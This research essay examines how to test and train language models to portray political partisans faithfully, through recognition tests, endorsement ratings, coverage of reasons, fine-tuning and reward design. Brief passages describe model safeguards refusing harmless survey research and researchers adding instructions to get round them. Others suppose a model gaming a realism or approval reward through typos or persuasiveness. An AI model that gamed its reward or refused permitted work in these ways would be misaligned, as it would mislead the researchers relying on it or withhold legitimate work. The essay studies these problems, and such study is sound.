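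To see what 59% would mean, suppose judges recognise the simulation in a share k of the pairs and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2,

which reaches 59% when k is 18%. The simulation could be giving itself away in nearly one pair in five.

Researchers use equivalence testing to check whether any difference is too small to matter. In the usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, they first set bounds on what they will treat as negligible. They might choose 45% to 55% accuracy, since judges who recognise the simulation in one pair in ten and guess on the rest would score 55%. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true accuracy could be 55% or higher and one for whether it could be 45% or lower. If they can reject both possibilities, they can conclude that real and simulated arguments are equivalent for their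 purposes.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). The table shows this check for three invented results.

| Correct | Independent judgments | 90% interval | Shown to differ from guessing? | Shown to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 400 | 49.9% to 58.1% | No | No |
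| 51% | 1,600 | 48.9% to 53.1% | No | Yes |
| 54% | 10,000 | 53.2% to 54.8% | Yes | Yes |

The first result is inconclusive. In the last one, judges can detect the simulation, but too rarely to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Even a perfect simulation would need about 860 judgments to have an 80% chance of passing with these bounds. Lakens recommends setting the bounds before collecting data, since otherwise researchers could widen them until the simulation passed.

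*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes that participants could not tell human and machine news texts apart, but it does not report an equivalence test. Participants rated how likely each text was to come from a machine, and their average ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). A non-significant result doesn't establish that people can't tell the texts apart. The conclusion may well be right, though, because the difference was only 0.04 standard deviations and would probably have passed an equivalence test with bounds of 0.2.

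That calculation treats all 2,318 judgments as independent, although they came from 1,054 people. Some people are better judges than others, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment each from ten people. If each person makes m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person, researchers can divide the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 40 Republicans make the 400 judgments, ten each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 400 judgments are equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the 95% interval for 54% widens to about 47% to 61%. Reusing texts causes a similar problem, because one clumsy argument shown to 20 judges can lower the model's score 20 times.

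In *Can Humans Tell?*, judges also became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments. A simulation that fools Republicans on their first pair may no longer fool them after 20, so researchers should report results for early and late judgments separately.

### Why recognition is not enough

Judges often rely on style. Jones and Bergen's participants most often explained their choices by pointing to language, such as a typo, and only rarely to knowledge or reasoning. A Republican could likewise spot a simulated argument by its lack of spelling mistakes without finding anything wrong with the reasons it gives.

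Software is even more sensitive to style. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models, most of them small, write replies in the style of real social media users. Even after the researchers tried several ways to make the replies more realistic, a classifier could identify the models' replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Toxicity was one of the most consistent clues, as were hashtags and emojis on Twitter.

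They also found that replies chosen to be hard to detect were less similar in meaning to what the users had written. A developer who optimised a simulated Republican only to pass as real could therefore make it more convincing but less accurate.

### Endorsement

Endorsement comes closer to Anthropic's goal that each side should "recognize and support" Claude's account of its views. The largest study of this kind, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 7,434 Americans rate answers to political questions on 20 issues. GPT-5.4 wrote some of the answers from the perspective of one side. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on that side gave these answers an average approval of about 0.75, and people on the other side gave them just under 0.5.

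An average of 0.75 is the same as answering "agree" to "I approve of this AI response". This is encouraging, but it's unclear whether 0.75 is high, because the participants did not rate arguments by real supporters for comparison. When Brand and colleagues tested human impostors, non-vegans were lukewarm even about each other's genuine arguments.

Approval is also a vague measure. Stray and colleagues asked separately about approval, bias, fairness and whether the answer included the participant's view, and found that the ratings were strongly correlated. People who liked an answer seem to have rated it highly on everything. A question such as "Does this text state your reasons?" could have the same problem, so researchers should also ask adherents to mark each sentence they agree with and each one they would never say. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) used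 a similar question, asking people whom an AI agent had represented in a policy discussion whether it had said things they wouldn't say, as well as whether it had been accurate.

Two questions are enough to distinguish a typical argument from a steelman. The invented figures below show what share of people who oppose handgun licences answer yes to each.

| Argument against licences | "Is this one of your reasons?" | "Would you want it to speak for you?" |
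|---|---|---|
| Criminals will not apply for licences | 70% | 45% |
| A woman who has left a violent partner can't wait weeks | 15% | 80% |
| The police would refuse poor and black applicants | 5% | 20% |

The typical argument, about criminals, does better on the first question, and the steelman, about the woman, does better on the second. The argument about the police, which came from a critic, gets little support on either.

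Adherents should write down their reasons before they read any simulated arguments, because after reading a good argument they may sincerely believe they already held it. People can also prefer a model's account of their opinion to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph, edited an AI version and then chose between the two. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Adherents may therefore endorse a simulated argument even if they would not have written anything like it.

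A stricter test is to let the model act for someone. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) count a digital representative as successful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would reach with the person. But a representative can pass this test with unfaithful arguments. For example, a simulated opponent could help defeat a licensing bill, as the real opponent would have, by using arguments the real opponent rejects.

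### Coverage of reasons

Recognition and endorsement judge one text at a time, so a model could pass both by repeating the same stock argument. To detect this, researchers would have to compare many simulated arguments with the reasons of many adherents:

1. A few hundred adherents write why they hold the position, without seeing any model's text.
2. Coders split the answers into separate reasons, merge those that mean the same thing and count how often each appears.
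3. The model writes the same number of answers at about the same length.
4. Coders who don't know which answers are simulated match them to the list.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* automates part of this. Its method, PLURALEVAL, splits people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. The paper also found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user revealed their own belief. Many people who talk to a simulated opponent will state an opposing view, so researchers should repeat the test with a user who does the same.

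Suppose adherents give 20 reasons, and 6 of them make up 80% of all mentions. A model that gives only those 6 covers 80% of reasons weighted by frequency but only 30% (6 of 20) unweighted. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, which here is the share of the model's reasons that real adherents gave. With H for the adherents' reasons and M for the model's,

unweighted coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

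validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

| The model's reasons | Weighted coverage | Unweighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 common ones | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| The 14 rare ones | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| All 20, and 20 that no adherent gave | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If validity weren't measured, the last model would look perfect even though half of its reasons are invented. Which coverage score to use depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants to know what most voters will say needs high weighted coverage, while a committee looking for overlooked objections needs the rare reasons too.

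The two scores can differ just as much in real data. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found six distinct viewpoints on gun control among their American participants. In their illustration, an answer that represents only two of these viewpoints, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, scores 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The eight models they tested averaged 0.39 unweighted across 60 questions. The models gave ordinary answers rather than simulating a party, and the researchers measured viewpoints, not reasons.

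Even complete coverage can conceal the wrong emphasis. In the earlier handgun example, 35 of the 60 real opponents talked about defending a remote home, 15 feared confiscation and 10 cited the Second Amendment. If the numbers in the simulation are 2, 2 and 56, all three reasons are present and every coverage score is 100%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares, reveals the problem:

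½ × (|35 − 2| + |15 − 2| + |10 − 56|) / 60 ≈ 0.77.

In other words, 77% of the simulated opponents would have to change their main reason to match the real ones.

Real people would not cover the whole list either. If a second group of adherents gives 17 of the 20 reasons, researchers should compare the model's count with 17 rather than 20. The respondent coverage gap uses the same kind of baseline for survey answers, and *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* uses one for open-ended writing. That paper found that models covered much less of the human range than other people did, and mostly missed unusual writing.

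The list of reasons also depends on the coders. If they split "self-defence" into three reasons (burglaries, remote homes and violent partners), the unweighted score changes more than the weighted one. Two teams should therefore code the answers separately and report how much their scores differ.

### Failures that each part misses

Each part of the test can miss a failure that another would catch.

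| Failure | Recognition | Endorsement | Coverage of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one stock argument | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The reasons are right but the style is wrong | Catches it | May miss it | Misses it |
| The style is right but the reasons are wrong | May miss it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The model gives a steelman when asked for a typical argument | May miss it | Catches it if adherents answer both questions | Catches it if few adherents gave that reason |

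All three measures could miss a simulation that gets individual people wrong, for example by giving religious members the reasons of secular ones. Detecting this would require comparing reasons within smaller groups, which would take many more adherents. The design also covers only written arguments, so a simulated opponent might pass and still concede too easily in a long conversation.

### Length, polish and civility

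Answer length can distort every part of the test. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer had 31 words and four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and one theme. Yet the models' answers were more alike, and only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of people's. A model's answer can therefore cover more reasons than a person's, even if the models' answers as a group represent people's views badly.

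Matching real and simulated arguments for length is fairly easy, but matching them for polish and civility is harder, because the test should partly measure those qualities. If editors correct real Republicans' spelling and remove their insults, judges have to focus on the reasons, but the test can no longer detect a simulation that is too polite. Researchers could run the recognition test twice, once with the original texts and once with edited ones. If judges spot the simulation only in the original texts, its polish or civility probably gave it away. The people who wrote the real arguments should check the edited versions, since editing can change the meaning.

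### Who counts as an adherent

A party's members disagree, so the score depends on who the judges are. In the handgun example, 60 of every 100 members oppose licences. Suppose 90% of these opponents say that a text states their reasons, and none of the other members do. The text scores 90% among opponents but only 54% in the whole party. The 90% score is the right one if the text is presented as "why some members oppose licences", but the 54% score suggests that it would be misleading to present it as the party's view. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping people by their position on each issue instead of by party.

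Averages can also hide disagreement among people who hold the same position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a viewpoint as covered if the people who hold it rate an answer at least 4 out of 5, on average, for how well it represents them. An answer would meet that threshold if three-quarters of them rated it 5 and the rest rated it 1 ("not at all represented"). Researchers should therefore also report how many of a position's supporters reject a text outright.

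Choosing well-informed judges may help less than expected. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) found that people who knew the speakers well judged the authenticity of real and generated debate answers much as everyone else did. The experts on Dennett did better, but few people know their party as well as those experts knew Dennett.

### Models as judges

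Human judges are expensive, so developers will want to replace them with models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's writing and their ratings of other answers, and having it predict their next rating. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the participant's average rating of the other answers as the prediction was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

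They also report a correlation of 0.88 between the rankings of models by human and predicted ratings. This overstates the agreement, because they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Gemini greatly overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, moving it from seventh place to first. The models' scores were close together, so neither ranking is very reliable, but a developer relying on Gemini would have chosen a model that people rated near the bottom.

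The result also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. The benchmark's original prompt tells the judge to decide whether a whole answer represents a particular person. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead has the judge check whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view. An answer that gives a Republican's view one sentence out of ten could fail under the first prompt and pass under the second.

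A model judge may also treat the two sides' reasons differently, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that models favoured left-wing users' arguments. They graded answers by a majority vote of several models, excluded any model from grading its own answers and checked the results against human labels. A test of fidelity would need to check the judge against human labels separately for each party. Model judges seem better suited to matching reasons to a list, which human coders can verify, than to deciding whether Republicans would feel represented.

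### Arguments already in the training data

If the real arguments come from old forums or published datasets, the model's training data may include them. The model could then pass the recognition test by reproducing a real Republican's post almost word for word. That argument would be authentic, but it wouldn't show that the model could represent Republicans on an issue its training data didn't cover.

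Researchers can search for long matching passages, as the study of Dennett did. But a search won't find paraphrases, and few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data. It is safer to collect new arguments for every test, keep them private, and include some issues that arose after the model's training ended. A model that simulates a party well on abortion but badly on a new issue has probably learned the party's familiar arguments but not how its members reach a view.

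## Training a model to represent opponents faithfully

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to improve a simulated partisan, but prompts that warn against stereotypes have only partly reduced stereotyping. Developers can also give the model more information about real people, train it on survey answers, or reward it for arguments that a party's members accept. Each of these methods takes more work than the one before, and they improve different aspects of fidelity.

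### Interviews with real people

Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran the best-known test of giving a model richer information, now published as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on social issues. A model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. These simulations scored 85% in the study's first version, from 2024.

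*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% figure is a ratio, like the 88% for the Twin-2K-500 twins. It is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. It does not mean that 85% of the answers were right, and even a useless simulation would score far above zero. The raw figures from the 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, show this.

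| Basis for the answers | Matches the person | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics, including political orientation | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without any information about individuals. Using the interview closes half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers raises that to two-thirds. This is a large gain, but much smaller than a reader would infer from "92%".

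The score also covers only answers to a questionnaire. It doesn't measure whether a simulated Republican gives the real person's reasons or argues in the same way. It doesn't measure how people act when money is at stake either, and the interviews did not improve predictions in economic games with real payments. Simulations that are accurate for individuals can also misrepresent the group. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics and 0.38 for those with interviews and surveys. Even with interviews and surveys, the simulated people's attitudes therefore matched their ideology more closely than the real people's did.

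Park and colleagues also replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the facts people mentioned. The original wording might matter more in a conversation, which a multiple-choice survey can't test.

This method is attractive for someone who wants to talk to a simulated opponent because each simulation represents a real person who has explained their life and opinions at length. A user could talk to several, chosen at random from a party's members, and hear some of the disagreement within it. However, each simulation requires an interview with a willing participant. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

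### Why more facts may not improve a poll

Verasight's trials were less encouraging. In the second, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), Morris, Leff and Enns added voting records and people's real opinions of Trump's tariffs. The version with the most information still missed the overall result on immigration by 11.3 points. A different set-up was most accurate on each of the three questions, so a researcher could not have known in advance which to choose.

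The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mainly measured whether simulations matched individuals, while Verasight mainly compared totals. The tariff answers improved agreement with individuals but did not improve the totals, possibly because the models assigned undecided people to the wrong side.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people approve of a president. One simulation gets 30 people wrong, 15 in each direction, so it still reports 50% approval. Another gets only 20 wrong, but all 20 are people who disapprove and are recorded as approving, so it reports 70%. The second simulation is more accurate about individuals but much less accurate about overall approval. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this trade-off in practice. It also found that errors on a question about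 vaccine safety were larger for Republicans than for Democrats, by a factor of 1.4 with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even very detailed profiles may add little to a poll. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* that the average answer of the Twin-2K-500 twins was about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people.

More human data may have made Verasight's later pipeline more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 only demographics, ideology, party and past vote, and found an average error of 12.1 points on political questions. The later pipeline, from June, had an average error of 6.6 points, but the questions and other parts of the method also differed. Morris and colleagues estimate that the pipeline's human data would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect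 on their own panel.

### Training on a group's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on a specialised set of examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 survey questions with the answers of 22 American groups, including Democrats and Republicans. They trained models to predict what share of a group chose each answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty:

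D = Σ p(a) × log [p(a) / q(a)].

Here p(a) is the real share of the group that gave answer a, q(a) is the share the model predicts, and the sum runs over all the answers. A perfect prediction has a penalty of 0. In the invented example below, 70% of a party opposes a policy and 30% supports it.

| Predicted opposition | Predicted support | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.13 |
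| 95% | 5% | 0.32 |

Both wrong predictions are off by 25 points, but the penalty is two and a half times as large for the one that puts the minority near zero. If the model gave the minority zero probability, the penalty would be infinite. This makes the method well suited to correcting flattening.

Suh and colleagues trained four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, and tested them on questions they had not seen. Training reduced the distance from the real answers by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for each model, according to the paper's results table, though the summary gives 32% to 46%. The models improved by a similar amount on the GSS, which a different organisation runs.

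Training Llama 2 7B reduced the distance from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats and from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans. The distance also fell for groups that were not in the training data, such as people who call themselves "very conservative" (from 0.208 to 0.107), although the data included conservatives in general. The trained model was still well short of perfect, since two random samples of real people would differ by only about 0.02 to 0.03. Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much data would reduce the average distance for one model only from 0.096 to 0.07.

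The training also treats each question separately, so it does not correct how opinions combine within each person. Calibrating answer shares has the same limitation and, unlike the training, cannot carry over to new questions.

### Newer training studies

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied how much data it takes to restore variety to a model's answers. They measured how often two answers drawn at random from the same group are identical. If a group is split 70–30, this happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that predicts a 95–5 split gives identical answers about 90% of the time, 1.56 times as often as the real group.

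Before training, three of the four small models gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models on three surveys. Training on very little data, however, made the fourth model's answers less varied than before.

A model can match the variety of a group's answers and still get the group's opinions wrong. If a model reversed the 70–30 split, two randomly drawn answers would still match 58% of the time. The groups were also defined by traits such as age, race and region, so the results may not apply equally well to political parties.

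Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. It matched people's General Social Survey answers 75.2% of the time when given their interviews and surveys, and 62.2% when given their demographics. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 69.0% with the interviews and surveys. The fine-tuned model was trained on other people's answers to the test questions, an advantage it would not have on a new issue.

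That advantage may explain why specialised models can do worse than general ones on new material. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator trained on surveys that is small enough to run on a laptop. On familiar kinds of opinion question, it got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new questions, both Claude models more accurately predicted the share of people choosing each answer.

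Researchers also have to decide how to use a limited supply of human answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that if they use all the answers for fine-tuning, they have none left to correct the model's estimates. They would also have none left to test the model.

A model can't learn to argue from survey answers, which lack people's reasons and the way they express them, so other researchers have trained models on free text. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on Reddit comments to make it both persuasive and ideologically consistent. Comments do show how people argue, but they come from people who choose to argue online, so a model trained on them may learn to sound like a party's most active posters.

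### How post-training narrows the range of voices

Most simulations of partisans use models that have already been through post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after this stage. On 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, the models either answered in an interview as a member of a group, such as Democrats or Republicans, or estimated what share of the group would choose each answer.

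The versions without post-training were better at speaking as members. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained versions exaggerated them to about twice their real size. The post-trained versions also repeated themselves much more, even at a high temperature.

The results for estimating answer shares were mostly the opposite. Two of the three models became more accurate after post-training, and the third hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, did best. A model can evidently estimate how a party's opinions vary but still fail to reproduce that variety when it simulates members one at a time.

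Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant playing a partisan, which makes all the partisans somewhat alike. They acknowledge that post-training may simply make the output less random. Their results also don't show that models without post-training are good simulations. On one of the two measures of error, those models beat an even split across all answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Companies rarely release their strongest models without post-training, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for them.

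A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training can cause this kind of loss. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models could do this easily at first, but as training continued they increasingly gave the favoured answer regardless of the instruction.

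The models mostly could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the other side, and only occasionally recognised it but failed to give it. The researchers therefore took versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost completely lost the ability to recognise or give the other side's answer, and trained them to identify which answer matched each side. Both abilities recovered to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their preference when nobody asked for a particular side.

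Part of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tasks. The damage is probably less severe in commercial models, because developers train them on many goals at once. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a view of its own and represent the opposite one, if its training includes practice at telling the two apart.

### Adherents as judges

None of these methods, nor Claude's character training, directly rewards a model for arguments that a party's members recognise as their own. Reinforcement learning with those members as judges could do this. The following procedure is a proposal:

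1. Adherents of a position write down their reasons for holding it.
2. The model writes several arguments for the position in an adherent's voice.
3. Other adherents rate whether each argument states their reasons and whether they would say it themselves.
4. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, because people can't rate every argument that training requires.
5. Training makes highly rated arguments more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
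6. New adherents test the result on issues that were not part of the training.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to the proposal in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic feedback, one representing an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other an audience that was 90% Republican. They calculated the feedback from survey answers given by members of each party. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral 7B, 21% for GPT-OSS 20B and 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In every training run, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

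This shows that a party's preferences can shape a model's answers beyond the questions used in training. But the feedback changed the model's own answers, while the proposal is meant to change only how it portrays a party. To keep these separate, developers could apply the reward only when the prompt asks the model to speak as a partisan. They should also train the model to portray both parties at the same time, since experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that training it on one party alone could weaken its portrayal of the other.

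Another option is to reward the model for being mistaken for a real adherent. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) cites a study that used this kind of reward to train a model to write human-like responses. The paper's own experiments use questions with verifiable answers, and reward a model when a judge can't distinguish its answers from a stronger model's. Political reasons can't be checked against an answer key, so a model simulating a Republican could earn the reward through typos and slang alone.

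### Ways the reward could fail

Adherents of a view may give the highest ratings to arguments that make them sound better informed and more reasonable than they are, much as people often preferred an AI's version of their opinion to their own. Besides the recognition test, researchers could mix in arguments by real adherents and check whether the simulated ones get higher ratings. Developers could then reward the model for ratings close to those of real arguments instead of for the highest ratings.

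**Rewards for the majority.** Suppose 60% of a party opposes handgun licences, 40% supports them, and members approve only of arguments for their own side. Arguments against licences then earn an average reward of 0.6 and arguments for them earn 0.4. In the standard form of reinforcement learning that Dierking and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded side by

exp(β × difference in reward),

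where β is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. A model that starts with the correct 60–40 split would argue against licences 80% of the time at β = 5 and 99% of the time at β = 20. The members' ratings were honest, but training on their average has almost removed the minority.

One solution is to have members rate only arguments for the position they hold, and to take the mix of positions from a poll. Dierking and colleagues propose another, which adds a penalty when the model's mix of views departs from a chosen target. With a 60–40 target and a moderately strong penalty (η = 1 in their notation), the majority's share in this example would never rise above about 65%, however large β became. They have so far tested a practical version only in two small experiments.

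*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* instead rewards a single answer for covering as many human perspectives as possible without repeating itself. This suits a summary of a party's opinions better than a conversation with one member, who would not normally hold all of them. Whichever method developers use, they could check whether minority views are missing by measuring the respondent coverage gap in survey answers and counting the distinct reasons given in arguments.

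Training on adherents' ratings could favour persuasive arguments over typical ones, because adherents may adopt a good argument once they have read it and then rate it as accurate. The risk is greater if the reward includes persuasion from the start, as it did in the Reddit experiment. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on whichever text most of a simulated audience preferred, including texts based on candidates' biographies, and describes the outcome in its subtitle as "emergent misalignment".

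As a check, researchers could compare the model's arguments throughout training with the reasons that adherents wrote down in the first step, and also measure how much the arguments change outsiders' opinions. If the arguments become more persuasive but no closer to the recorded reasons, the reward is making the model more persuasive rather than more faithful.

### Different rewards for different uses

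Even a reward without these faults would not suit every purpose. The table uses the earlier arguments against handgun licences.

| Purpose | What should earn a reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical portrait | Giving the reasons adherents recorded, about as often as they did | Criminals will not apply for licences |
| Steelman | Surviving objections while adherents still accept the argument | A woman who has left a violent partner can't wait weeks |
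| Civil conversation partner | Leaving listeners willing to talk to real opponents and better informed about them | Either argument, without insults |

Averaging the three rewards would probably produce a courteous opponent with excellent arguments, but it would badly mislead a campaign that used it to predict voters' reactions. Developers could instead train the model to follow separate instructions for each purpose and to tell users which kind of opponent it is simulating.

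False beliefs create a harder conflict between faithfulness and truthfulness. Suppose 30% of the people who oppose a licensing bill wrongly believe that it lets the police search homes without a warrant. A faithful set of simulated opponents would repeat this claim about 30% of the time. Training for truthfulness would remove it, and a legislator who consulted the simulation would not learn that the misunderstanding exists. Offensive opinions raise the same problem, and developers' safeguards can also interfere with harmless research. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get around GPT-5.2's restrictions on generating attitudes for minority groups.

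Describing a group is often safer than speaking as one of its members. A model could write that about 30% of opponents believe the bill allows such searches, that the bill does not allow them, and that these opponents worry about the police entering their homes. This reports the belief and how common it is without presenting it as true, and it uses the ability to estimate opinions, which post-training seems to preserve. A researcher who needs the argument in the opponents' own words could still ask the model to speak as an opponent and put a correction outside the speech. Adherents should judge whether the speech represents them, but someone else has to judge whether its claims are true.
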